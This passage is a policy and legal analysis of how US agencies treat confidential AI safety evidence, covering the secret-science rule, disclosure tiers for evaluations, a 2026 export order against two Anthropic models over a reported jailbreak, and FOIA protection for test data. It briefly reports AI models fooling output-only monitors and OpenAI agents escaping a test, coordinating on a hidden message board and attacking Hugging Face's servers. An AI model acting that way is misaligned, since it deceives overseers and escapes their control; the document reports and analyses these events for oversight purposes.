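On 27 January, the U.S. District Court for the District of Montana (2021) decided that the rule was substantive. The court reasoned that a rule that determines how the agency weighs particular evidence determines outcomes and not just process, according to EPA's later notice of the same title (2021). The ruling only postponed the rule's effective date, but EPA, now under the Biden administration, accepted that it had lacked the authority to issue the rule and asked the court to vacate it. The plaintiffs did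 not object, and the court vacated the rule on 1 February, 26 days after publication.

The Montana court decided that EPA could not impose a standing discount on closed data as an internal office procedure. It did not decide whether giving such data less weight is bad science. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *The Downfall of the “Secret Science” Rule*, EPA would need authority from Congress to reissue its rule. An agency that wanted a similar discount for private AI tests would probably need the same. An official who gives one private study less weight in a single decision, with reasons, is not imposing a standing discount. The court also cited a 2002 appeals decision on EPA's air standards, which called it "impractical and unnecessary" to make agencies obtain and publish the data behind every study they use.

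### The opponents' reply

Opponents of these measures argue that data can be withheld for reasons unrelated to its quality. The Six Cities researchers withheld data to protect their participants' medical information. In 2017 the American Association for the Advancement of Science and other scientific bodies and universities warned Congress that some public health studies are too large and long to repeat, and that no one can repeat an oil spill. EPA's own Science Advisory Board supported data sharing as a principle but called the 2020 proposal inconsistent with a scientific method that "requires all credible data be used."

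They also argue that such tests let officials choose which evidence counts. Under the 2021 rule, officials would have decided which studies were pivotal, how far to discount them and whether to grant an exemption. The Six Cities study seemed to qualify for an exemption because a third party had reanalysed it, but the Administrator could have refused to grant one. The Harvard programme adds that each exemption needed a written justification that opponents could challenge in court, so staff might have avoided using the study even when the rule allowed it.

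Opponents have newer examples from Executive Order 14303, the 2025 order on gold standard science. Gehrke and Pacenza's *A Year in, the Trump Administration is Exercising “Gold Standard” Suppression* (2026) reviews the order's first year for the Environmental Data and Governance Initiative, which tracks changes to federal websites. In June 2025 NOAA discontinued its site climate.gov and put up a banner citing the order, without saying what was wrong with the site. In March 2026 EPA invoked "gold standard science" when it proposed weaker limits on ethylene oxide, a toxic gas, and implied that newer studies had discredited the older evidence. Gehrke and Pacenza say that industry consultants, funded largely by industry, conducted the few newer studies that found the gas less toxic. They also report that EPA used the peer review record of an existing formaldehyde risk evaluation to justify a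 new calculation, then asserted that the new calculation needed no peer review.

Gehrke and Pacenza are critics of the administration, and none of these cases depended on whether outsiders could get a study's data. The cases are therefore weak evidence that a transparency test excludes sound studies. They are better evidence that officials can apply a quality standard selectively, most clearly in the formaldehyde case. Officials could do the same with AI by dismissing a developer's tests as secret when the results, whether reassuring or alarming, weigh against the decision they want to make.

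Supporters of the order answer that openness lets people catch this sort of thing. In *Restoring Gold Standard Science executive order directly confronts the reproducibility crisis*, a statement from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank, Marlo Lewis argues that the public and outside experts should be able to assess the science behind rules that affect their lives. But in earlier comments to E&E News, Lewis defended OMB's 2019 memorandum partly by saying that it did not bar agencies from using studies that nobody can reproduce.

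### Three tiers for AI safety claims

AI researchers have a more specific reason to distrust a score they cannot check. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work on attack success rates, which measure how often attempts to get past a model's safeguards succeed. That work found that differences between models often came from how researchers measured success rather than from the quality of the attacks. They also cite an experiment in which models gave dishonest answers that fooled every tested monitor that looked only at outputs. A reader with only the final score can't detect either problem.

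Vishwarupe and colleagues propose matching what authors may claim to what they disclose. By default, authors publish the prompts, code, scoring rubrics and model version, and the claim is treated as having full empirical support. If publication would create a material risk, they can choose controlled disclosure, in which a confidential panel or approved independent auditors examine the material. The public then gets a summary, the reasons for the redactions and an account of what the reviewers covered. Vishwarupe and colleagues consider the support from controlled disclosure strong but qualified.

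Restricted disclosure is for evidence that no outsider can review, even in confidence. Authors may mention such a result as context, but they may not use it as the basis for saying that a model is below a danger threshold, that its safeguards are adequate or that the evaluations support its release.

An invented example in the paper shows what controlled review might add. A developer claims that a model stayed below its threshold for helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons on 2,400 test prompts. The panel finds the claim adequately supported, with caveats. The AI judge that scored the answers disagreed with most human raters on about 8% of a sample, and the developer had not accounted for this error in its threshold calculation. The testers had not run the model as an agent, with software that lets it take a series of actions, and they had not checked whether it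 behaved differently because it recognised a test. Any of these problems might change how an agency used the result, but a headline score would not reveal them.

The proposal is for conference papers and explicitly does not address how governments should regulate models. An agency that adopted its tiers would be following a stricter standard than the OMB guidelines, which seem to allow some reliance on results that nobody can reproduce. The agency could not conclude that a model was below a danger threshold based on a test that no outsider had been able to review, no matter how many checks its own staff had run.

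The demand for publicly checkable evidence is hardest to meet for the most hazardous tests. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that reviewers already handle classified research and undisclosed software flaws in confidence. They answer the objection that strict rules would drive companies away by arguing that readers learn something about a laboratory's claim if it cannot meet even the controlled standard.

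### Cotra's argument for open evidence

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) draws on experience of METR's investigations, though Cotra writes in a personal capacity. It concerns loss of control, the risk that AI systems escape human direction. Cotra thinks it is premature to ask outside auditors to verify companies' safety claims, because the claims are too general and imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra thinks companies should publish far more concrete evidence, and outside investigators should form hypotheses about the risk and look for ways to test them.

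Investigators should then publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can. Readers would still have to trust that an evaluator such as METR was not lying, but they would rely as little as possible on its judgment about difficult scientific questions. Cotra expects companies to benefit, because they mostly learn about each other's safety work from public documents, and legal and social barriers make it hard for them to share details privately. Scientists outside the companies, who have less to gain from rapid development, could join the debate over standards. Readers could also tell a rigorous evaluator from an overly friendly one.

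If a federal risk estimate cites a confidential reviewer who found a developer's test sound, the public has to trust the reviewer as well as the developer. Publishing the reviewer's evidence would let readers judge the reviewer's competence, even if the developer's files stayed confidential.

Cotra admits that full transparency is out of reach. METR published an appendix on its methods with its report on an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but did not publish its prompts or code. A related forum post, *Total research transparency would be nice*, complains that evaluators have to justify in advance all the information they want to share. A strict public-data rule would count against METR's report, although Cotra says that a careful reader can interpret it about as well as its authors can. Cotra argues for producing and publishing more evidence but does not ask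 anyone to ignore or discount private evidence, so it takes a further step to conclude that an agency should give private evidence less weight.

### Exclusion, discounting and the direction of error

An agency can exclude a private study, as the secret science bills and the 2018 proposal mostly would have done, or discount it by giving it less weight than an equally good public study, as the 2021 rule did.

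Excluding studies the public cannot check leaves officials less discretion than discounting them, at least if there are no exemptions. But exclusion lets a developer keep an alarming study out of the federal estimate by refusing to open it to public scrutiny. The incentive is better for a reassuring study, which the developer must open if it wants the result to count. Discounting creates weaker versions of the same incentives and requires officials to decide how large the discount should be.

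Simple arithmetic shows what either approach does to an estimate. Let public studies put the risk at P and private studies put it at S, with weights p and s that reflect how reliable each group is. The combined estimate is (pP + sS) / (p + s). Now multiply the private weight by a discount factor d, between 0 for exclusion and 1 for full weight. The estimate changes by

(1 − d) × ps × (P − S) / [(p + s)(p + ds)].

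Everything in this expression except P − S is positive or zero, so a discount lowers the estimate when the private evidence is more alarming than the public evidence and raises it when the private evidence is more reassuring. The table shows the estimated uplift, in percentage points, from one public and one private study of equal reliability.

| Public study | Private study | Full weight | Half weight | Private study excluded |
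|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 20 | 16.7 | 10 |
| 30 | 10 | 20 | 23.3 | 30 |

These shifts are biases only if the private study deserved full weight. Closed data may hide mistakes that outsiders would have caught, and if so, a moderate discount makes the estimate more accurate on average. The case for a discount is stronger when the private result is reassuring, because the developer usually gains from that result and could have chosen which tests to share. An alarming result tends to hurt the company that reports it. A developer might still exaggerate risk because it wants its model to look powerful or welcomes rules that burden smaller rivals, but developers usually have more reason to understate it.

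A uniform discount ignores this difference. The restricted tier of Vishwarupe and colleagues partly accounts for it, because the conclusions they name as off limits are all reassuring. However, they also write in their summary of the tiers that restricted evidence cannot support "threshold-crossing" claims. If that includes a finding that a model has become dangerous, an agency following the rule could not base a public warning on a test that nobody else could review. A more sensible rule for a federal estimate would bar unreviewable evidence from establishing safety but still let it count as a sign of danger. OMB requires agencies to present information without bias, so an agency that adopted this rule would have to justify the unequal treatment by pointing to developers' incentives, not just to a general wish to be cautious.

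When there is no public study, as is likely for a model that only its developer can use, discounting the developer's confidential evidence does not change the average, because there is nothing else to average it with. If the agency has a prior expectation about the risk, however, the discount pulls the estimate towards that expectation. Excluding the evidence leaves the agency with no estimate, which people may take as a sign of safety. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that members of Congress opposed a California AI bill, SB 1047, arguing that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass-casualty harm from advanced models. If a developer privately held such evidence, an agency that had to exclude it could not use it to answer that argument.

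One weakness of treating alarming and reassuring evidence differently is that someone has to decide which is which. An uplift of 15 points is alarming if public studies found 5 but reassuring if they found 30. An official who has already seen the private result could choose the comparison that gives the preferred answer. The agency could limit this by publishing an estimate based on public evidence before its staff look at the developer's study.

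## The case that security-sensitive evidence belongs outside these rules

An agency can weigh private studies against public ones only if it plans to publish an estimate, and national security officials often don't. Suppose a tester finds a prompt that gets an AI model to write working cyber weapons. To make the finding reproducible in OMB's sense, the government would have to give the prompt to at least one outsider, which would raise the risk of a leak. The government may also have only hours to act, because any of the model's users might find the same prompt. On the third view, officials should handle such evidence through security channels and act on it without meeting the information quality rules.

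The government's conduct in 2026 is the best guide to this view, because officials acted on it but published little argument for it. The disputes that followed concerned export law and freedom of information, so any account of how the information quality rules apply to them is an inference.

### How a risk judgement can escape the rules

The OMB guidelines do not cover an estimate that stays inside government, and the security agencies now have a formal way to produce one. In Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), President Trump told them to develop a classified process for testing the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The agencies set a threshold, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models meet it and become "covered frontier models."

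An estimate can also leave the government without counting as disseminated. Agencies may share these classified assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate," and giving one to a few chosen companies probably does not distribute it to the public. OMB also excludes correspondence with individuals or persons, which presumably covers a letter to a single company. Sometimes an agency may not need a formal document. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the government's AI records, and its *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI privately agreed in late June to limit its newest models to partners the government had vetted. If officials relied on a risk estimate in those talks, the guidelines did not require them to publish it.

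The guidelines also exclude an agency's findings in an adjudication, a proceeding that decides the rights or duties of a named party. Refusing one developer a licence to export a model would count as an adjudication. OMB excluded these findings because adjudications already have safeguards that let the party contest them. That reason is weaker for a security order that takes effect before the party can respond.

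Section 8(b) of Executive Order 14303, on gold standard science, makes an exception for agency actions that "pertain to" military matters, foreign relations, national security or homeland security. The order does not apply to these actions unless the agency head decides, in his or her "sole and exclusive discretion," that it should, and to what extent. An agency that wants to skip the order's requirements for some other reason must ask OMB's director in writing and show good cause, but an agency head using section 8(b) need not ask anyone or give a reason. "Pertain to" is broad. An export control on AI models would almost certainly qualify, and so might a health agency's estimate of how much a model helps bioterrorists.

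If the agency head does not apply the order, staff have no duty under it to publish influential data, document uncertainties or say how likely their assumptions are. They also need not follow the order's instruction to rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" scenarios only where the law requires it or the scenarios are otherwise pertinent. That instruction suits security work badly, because security planners routinely prepare for unlikely attacks.

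But section 8(b) suspends only "the policies and requirements of this order." The Information Quality Act and OMB's guidelines stay in force. If the Commerce Secretary declined to apply the order and then published an influential estimate of AI cyber risk, the estimate would still have to meet OMB's reproducibility standard. An agency can therefore act on secret evidence, but if it publishes a number based on that evidence to win public support, the guidelines apply. This gives agencies a reason to act by private letter instead of issuing a public rule with a risk estimate.

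### The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend all access by foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Protect Democracy, the company had ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026).

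The department used an "is informed" letter, which lets its export-control bureau immediately require a single company to get a licence, without public notice or comment. The bureau had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. According to Rozenshtein, this was the first time the government had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

Rozenshtein relies on David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, for his account of the government's evidence. Sacks said a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable, a way around its safeguards. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model.

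Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed a few minor vulnerabilities. It said the government had known about them before Fable's release and that they also existed in other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. So the partner and the government had the evidence, and Anthropic knew enough about it to dispute its importance, but everyone else had only the two sides' descriptions.

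Anthropic's point about GPT-5.5 matters most for a risk estimate. If attackers could get the same help from GPT-5.5, which stayed on sale, withdrawing Fable removed little danger. Independent testers could have checked this by trying the jailbreak's tasks on both models, but they did not have the tasks, and the order had ended everyone's access to Fable.

Outside commentators therefore argued mostly about law and procedure. Transformer's commentary *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight, but calls the decision arbitrary because the government had no formal testing process and no agreed threshold for when a model is too dangerous to release. Rozenshtein considered the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear, and argued that a blanket ban on foreign access would need proof that Anthropic's safeguards were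 insufficient, which the two sides disputed.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more doubtful about the law. A person who uses Fable over the internet receives its answers but never its weights, the numbers that make up the model. The export-control bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and it has said that potential access to a technology does not amount to releasing it. According to the essay, in the letter that Bloomberg published on 16 June, Commerce cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including Russia and China, yet barred all foreign nationals. It did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Going by that description, even Anthropic got little reasoning about risk that it could answer.

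The order probably fell outside the information quality rules for several reasons. The department sent it as a letter to one company about that company's own products, for a national security purpose, and did not initiate Bloomberg's publication of it. Sacks had already left his post, and an anonymous official's remarks to a reporter are hardly an agency publication. The public heard the government's factual case, but the rules probably did not require any agency to show that it was accurate.

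The government had reasons to move fast and say little. Transformer quotes an official who told Axios that the model needed to stay locked down until the government's "national security apparatus is hardened," perhaps within a few weeks. If the jailbreak was as serious as Sacks said, publishing the evidence during those weeks would have shown attackers what to try before defenders were ready. A public rulemaking would have been far too slow to address the danger.

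This argument supports secrecy for a limited time. Commerce first restored Mythos 5 to "trusted partners" whose names it did not publish, and on 30 June it lifted all the export controls, 18 days after imposing them. That fits the official's timetable, but it would also fit if the department had come to accept Anthropic's view of the jailbreak. Once the models were back on sale, a summary of the evidence would have helped people tell which explanation was right, with less risk than in June, although a working jailbreak prompt might still have been dangerous to print.

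Some critics suspected a worse motive. Earlier in the year the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk," and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company. *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (Guariglia, 2026) reports that by 1 September a federal judge had agreed with Anthropic that the label was illegal retaliation for protected speech. Commerce issued the June order, so a ruling about the Defense Department is only weak evidence about Commerce's motives. But the ruling makes it harder to ask the public to trust a security judgement about Anthropic without seeing any of the evidence.

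### The unpublished review framework

In Executive Order 14409, signed ten days before the letter to Anthropic, the President also called for a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release. Under this framework, a developer could ask the government whether a model in development counts as a covered frontier model. The developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. The order states that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing. It requires the benchmarking process, but not the framework itself, to be classified.

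The administration finished the framework by its August deadline but did not publish it. An unnamed White House official acknowledged to Axios that the material was unclassified, but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone." The White House went through the framework with selected companies on 4 August. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview, and that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wants the text published.

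Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from people briefed on the meetings, whose accounts in Axios appear in Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026). They said that the framework covers closed models with advanced capabilities that could threaten national security, apparently without clearly defining either part of that test. It leaves out open models, which anyone can download. During a 30-day review, the developer would hold the model in a high-security environment, restrict its own employees' access and log every use. Officials from several parts of the administration would conduct the review. In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) still listed two questions as open: which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers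 from sharing models with foreign governments.

On 7 August, Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework's text, its legal authority and the names of the companies involved. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) also covered the equivalent records on GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which the government and AI companies find and fix software vulnerabilities. The group sued on 1 September and asked the court to order production of the records by the end of the month. It said it wanted only the unclassified rules for taking part, not the classified benchmarks or thresholds.

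The White House science office made the first release within two weeks. Nearly all of its 132 pages were redacted. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the release showed little except that two senior technology officials had taken part in the discussions. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides reached an agreement in September, but that the administration later declined to produce the key documents.

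Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes a letter of 30 October in which the government withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. One is the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July, and another is a seven-page draft executive order from May, which the government cites as its record of the legal authority for both programmes. The other 28, all emails except one letter, tell AI companies which trusted partners may use a covered model before release. The government said it drew those partners from confidential customer lists it received for national security purposes. Its index lists no record of the terms on which companies join GOLD EAGLE.

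The government's grounds for withholding the framework included the Freedom of Information Act's exemption for national security secrets, and it warned that disclosure could cause "grave damage." The exemption protects only properly classified material, so the claim is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. The government may have classified the document later, the official may have been wrong, or only some passages may be classified. If only some passages are classified, the government would normally have to release the rest, but it says it cannot reasonably separate any of it. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims in the documents it reviewed up to 6 November.

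The information quality rules do not require the government to publish a review procedure just because one exists, and a review procedure is not a risk estimate. But if the framework were published, readers could see what kind of evidence supports a decision to delay a model or let it proceed. At present, they cannot tell whether reviewers run their own tests during the 30 days or mostly read the developer's results.

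### Whether criteria can be public when evidence is not

In *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) accepts that the government should classify details that could help someone mount a cyberattack, but objects that it has hidden the whole process when narrower restrictions would do. Londoño considers the definition of a covered model and the criteria for evaluating one relatively safe to publish, and argues that if they stay secret, independent scholars cannot judge whether the evaluators are competent or their assumptions sound, and people will suspect favouritism whether a model passes or fails.

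Rozenshtein makes a related demand that Congress create a framework with "meaningful standards and a defined process" if the government is going to switch frontier models on and off as national security assets. Rozenshtein notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for something similar only days before the letter arrived. Amodei wanted the government to have the power to block a dangerous model in light of third-party assessment, with protections against political favouritism.

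The strength of Londoño's argument depends on which criteria the government publishes. A definition in words seems safe. Anthropic's published thresholds for biological and chemical weapons show roughly how much help the company considers too much, but nothing about how to make a weapon. Test items are the riskiest to publish, because a list of the exact cyber tasks that the NSA uses might reveal which American systems it considers exposed. A numerical pass mark falls somewhere in between. A developer could use it to tune a model to score just below the mark, but that is a poor reason to hide it only from the public, because the President's order already allows agencies to share their assessments with developers.

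Similarly, publishing the trusted partners' names might expose a company's customers or give attackers a list of targets, but publishing the criteria for choosing them would do neither. A rejected company would need those criteria to find out whether it had been treated fairly. The government may well be right to protect parts of the seven-page framework. It is much less plausible that the whole document must be withheld, since officials have already gone through it with companies that have their own commercial interests.

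### What the public loses

If an estimate falls outside the rules, nobody can use them to request a correction. The information quality rules allow requests only for information that the agency has disseminated. Under Executive Order 14303, a senior appointee at each agency handles alleged violations and corrects scientific information, but there is no violation to report if the agency head has not applied the order. Anthropic disputed facts that an official could have checked, such as whether the government already knew about the vulnerabilities. It could argue with the department in private or go to court, but it could not demand a correction under the information quality rules.

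Courts can be slow for this purpose. Legion LegalTech sued over the June order on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later. According to Harvard Law Review, the company's arguments concerned what counts as an export and whether the law protects the models as informational materials. A judge could have ruled for either side on those questions without deciding how dangerous the jailbreak was.

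The public also loses the chance to comment before a decision takes effect. Had Commerce proposed a rule, security researchers could have compared Fable with its competitors, and business customers could have explained how a sudden withdrawal would hurt them. Commenters might also have pointed out that a ban on foreign users would cut off Americans too, although Transformer thinks the government knew and intended this.

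Outside error-checking is probably the greatest loss, and a case from the same summer gives some idea of its value. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped an internal test and broke into Hugging Face's servers. As Protect Democracy recounts, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on 26 August. The same day, METR and Redwood Research, another independent group, published an analysis based on about 1,300 transcripts. The two groups reconstructed how some 1,200 AI agents had coordinated on an unsanctioned message board and how about 700 of them had joined the attack. Both reports were public within roughly six weeks of the incident.

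An attack that has ended is easier to describe than a jailbreak that still works, so the case does not prove that Commerce could have been equally open on 12 June. But it suggests that evidence about a sensitive security incident need not stay private for long. Protect Democracy adds that the government's secrecy now hampers people working on this kind of failure, because they cannot find out whether the federal framework tests for it.

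Secret evidence can still get some scrutiny. The NSA director must consult other agencies before designating a model, and the government can show classified material to scientists with security clearances. Several companies agreed under a White House accord in September 2026 to hire outside auditors, who might catch errors in the developers' own tests. But the agencies the director consults all answer to the same President, and a cleared scientist cannot tell the public that a secret estimate is wrong.

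Secrecy also makes it harder to learn from experience. If the government had published even a rough estimate in June of what attackers could do with Fable, researchers could have compared it with what happened after the model returned on 30 June. A record of such comparisons would show whether officials tend to overstate or understate the danger and help people decide how far to trust the next order issued without evidence.

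## Which evaluation data the law protects from disclosure

Supporters and sceptics of confidential evidence disagree first about how much of it has to stay confidential. An agency has a good justification for leaving a developer's transcripts out of the record if the law forbids publishing them. The justification is weaker if the developer merely prefers to keep them private, because the agency could have asked for permission to publish them or declined to rely on them.

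The relevant laws mostly restrict what officials may disclose, and only after a company has given them the information. A developer is free to publish its own tests, with a few exceptions such as classified material and the personal data of volunteers. Calling an evaluation "legally protected" therefore usually means that the government may not release it without the developer's consent.

### The Trade Secrets Act and Exemption 4

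The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's trade secrets or similar confidential business information that they learned in their jobs, unless another law authorises the disclosure. An offender can be dismissed and imprisoned for up to a year. The Supreme Court held in *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979) that companies cannot sue under the Act itself but can ask a court to stop an agency from releasing information in breach of it.

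The Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, has a matching exception in Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and other "commercial or financial information obtained from a person" that is privileged or confidential. An exemption on its own only permits an agency to withhold a record. But the federal appeals court in Washington has read the Trade Secrets Act to reach at least as far as Exemption 4, so an official who finds that the exemption applies must generally withhold the record. The Department of Justice therefore treats the exemption as non-discretionary under the 2025 order on gold standard science.

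For decades, a company's information had to meet a fairly demanding test to count as "confidential." The Department of Justice traces this history in *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling*. Under *National Parks*, a 1974 appeals court decision, an agency could withhold the information only if releasing it would make it harder for the government to get such information in the future or would substantially harm the company's competitive position. In *Critical Mass* (1992), the same court limited that test to information that companies had to submit. It set an easier test for information they gave voluntarily, which agencies could withhold if the company customarily kept it from the public.

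The Supreme Court discarded the competitive-harm test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store redeemed in food stamps over five years. The department released the names and addresses of more than 321,000 retailers but withheld the amounts. After a trial, a district judge found the predicted harm to the stores speculative and ordered the department to release the figures. The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three, according to SCOTUSblog's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. The majority reasoned that "confidential" just means private or secret. Information qualifies at least when its owner "customarily and actually" treats it as private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Justice Breyer, writing for the three partial dissenters, would still have required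 some genuine harm to the owner's business.

Suppose a law required a developer to submit its tests of a model it retired years ago. Under *National Parks*, a requester might have obtained them because rivals would learn little from them. Since *Argus Leader*, the agency can withhold the tests if the company, and probably its industry, keeps such records private. Legal protection for submitted evidence therefore depends largely on what the developer chooses to keep secret.

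The law doesn't protect everything a developer chooses to keep confidential, because the information must also be commercial. In a 2023 case about the suppliers of an execution drug, the appeals court in Washington held that information is not commercial merely because its release would have commercial consequences. A training method easily qualifies as commercial. A transcript in which a model tries to deceive its testers is less certain to qualify. The developer could call it a record of product testing, and a requester could answer that the company mainly fears bad publicity.

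A separate requirement may also have restored part of the competitive-harm test. Since 2016, agencies have been allowed to withhold a record only if they foresee that releasing it would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits its release. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), a dispute over drug approval records, a federal appeals court interpreted this as harm to the company's commercial or financial interests. An agency could argue that the Trade Secrets Act prohibits release anyway, which would make the 2016 requirement largely irrelevant in these cases.

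Exemption 4 covers only information from outside the government. If CAISI tests a developer's model itself, the score is the government's information, although CAISI could still withhold details that would reveal the developer's secrets. Showing companies a document that officials wrote, such as the review framework that Protect Democracy is suing to obtain, also does not bring it under Exemption 4.

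### What a promise of confidentiality changes

*Argus Leader* left open whether the government has to promise secrecy for the exemption to apply. The Department of Justice advises agencies to consider both how the company treats the information and whether the agency gave an assurance of secrecy. An agency can give that assurance expressly, in a letter, website notice or regulation, or implicitly, for instance by having protected similar records for years. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)* reports that several courts have since held that a company need not show any assurance. The exemption may therefore still cover transcripts that a developer volunteers to CAISI without a secrecy agreement.

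An agency can preserve its ability to publish a developer's material by announcing, before the developer submits it, that it intends to publish. In the Department of Justice's view, information loses its confidential character on submission if the agency had told the company it would disseminate the information. If an agency accepts a developer's uplift study without saying this and decides a month later to include it in a public risk estimate, it has probably lost the chance to publish the study without the developer's consent.

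CAISI's testing agreements are voluntary, so a developer that reads such a notice can withhold its study, and the centre will see more if it promises secrecy than if it promises publication. But it could promise to protect prompts and transcripts while giving notice that it will publish the number of volunteers, the size of the effect, the scoring method and a general description of the elicitation. OMB's guidelines require an agency to disclose roughly this information in all cases. If the agency signs a blanket promise of confidentiality before anyone has thought about a public estimate, it could be unable to meet that requirement.

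Developers do not necessarily lose protection by showing their evidence to a few outsiders. In *Landano*, a 1993 case about FBI informants, the Supreme Court held that people can speak in confidence even if they know that a limited number of others will hear what they said. The Department of Justice uses that case as a guide to Exemption 4. On this reasoning, Anthropic did not give up the confidentiality of the redacted parts of its risk reports by letting METR read them.

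### When releasing data is a taking of property

The government may also have to pay if it breaks a promise to keep data secret, because the Constitution requires just compensation when it takes private property for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984), the chemical company Monsanto argued that EPA would take its property by disclosing the data it had submitted to register pesticides, or by using them to evaluate competitors' applications. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that trade secrets can be property. Whether disclosure would take that property depended largely on whether Monsanto had a reasonable, investment-backed expectation that EPA would keep the data secret, which varied with when Monsanto had submitted them.

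Before 22 October 1972, the pesticide statute did not address disclosure. The Trade Secrets Act already applied to EPA's staff, but the U.S. Supreme Court said that it was "not a guarantee of confidentiality to submitters of data." EPA had made no express promise of confidentiality either, so disclosing data submitted in this period would not be a taking. From 22 October 1972 until 30 September 1978, companies could designate data as trade secrets under the statute, with an assurance that EPA would not disclose them. The Court held that disclosing data submitted in those years might be a taking under certain conditions. Congress then amended the statute to make health and safety data public, and companies that applied afterwards could expect only as much secrecy as the new terms allowed.

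A developer that gives CAISI its tests under a written promise is in a similar position to Monsanto between 1972 and 1978. If Congress later had the tests disclosed, the developer could claim compensation for any trade secrets in them. It probably could not prevent the disclosure on that ground, because the Court also held that a company cannot block an authorised taking when it can sue for compensation afterwards. Congress could reduce the compensation owed by setting the terms of disclosure before developers submit anything.

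Advance warning may not always be enough. Pesticide makers received something valuable for their data, a registration that let them sell the product. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to give the state each brand's ingredients, which it could publish. The companies had fair warning, but the judges still found an unconstitutional taking. Developers do not need a federal licence to release a model, so a statute that simply ordered them to publish their elicitation code might meet the same objection. A statute limited to test results would be safer, because a score reveals little about how to build or improve a model.

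### Health and safety studies of pesticides and chemicals

The 1978 pesticide amendments are the best precedent for treating safety evidence differently from other business secrets. They give the public access to the purpose, methods and results of tests on registered pesticides, and to information about the pesticides' effects on people, animals and the environment. Companies can still protect their manufacturing processes and, in most circumstances, the identity of inert ingredients. Congress worried that foreign competitors would use the data to register products abroad, so it barred EPA from knowingly giving it to multinational pesticide producers or their agents.

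Congress took a similar approach to industrial chemicals in the Toxic Substances Control Act. Once a chemical is on the market, its maker generally cannot keep a health and safety study secret by claiming business confidentiality. The statute defines such studies to include the underlying data. It makes exceptions for information that would reveal how the company makes the chemical or, for a mixture, the proportions of its ingredients.

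A similar rule for AI would presumably cover tests of whether a model can help people cause mass harm, evade its developer's control or defeat its own safeguards. The public would learn what each test was for, how the testers ran it, how many attempts they made and what they found. Training methods, model weights and internal engineering tools would stay secret. For the uplift study, the public would see the number of volunteers, how long they had, the scoring rules and every volunteer's score, though perhaps not the name of the pathogen.

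Elicitation would be the hardest part to classify because it is a test method that can also improve a commercial product, which makes it something like a manufacturing process too. With a weedkiller, the factory's process for making it has little to do with how a laboratory feeds it to rats. Describing the elicitation without printing the prompts, a compromise that seems open to agencies under OMB's guidelines, might work here too.

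The pesticide provision covers registered products, and the chemicals exception mostly covers chemicals that companies sell. An AI rule limited to models on sale would not cover internal systems such as Anthropic's Model 2.

### The objection that test details are dangerous

Publishing a toxicology study rarely makes the chemical more dangerous, but publishing a transcript in which a model correctly explains how to enhance a pathogen could help someone do it. An AI rule copied from the pesticide statute would require disclosure of some of this material, so it would need an exception for hazardous details.

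The Freedom of Information Act has no general exemption for dangerous information. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the Navy could not use an exemption for personnel rules to withhold data and maps about explosives stored at a base in Washington State. It noted that the government could classify such records or ask Congress for a new exemption. Similarly, if CAISI wrote its own hazardous biology questions and nobody classified them, it might struggle to withhold them. If a developer wrote the same questions and submitted them privately, Exemption 4 would probably protect them, but for commercial reasons rather than because they are dangerous. A health and safety rule for AI that removed this commercial protection would therefore also remove it from hazardous material.

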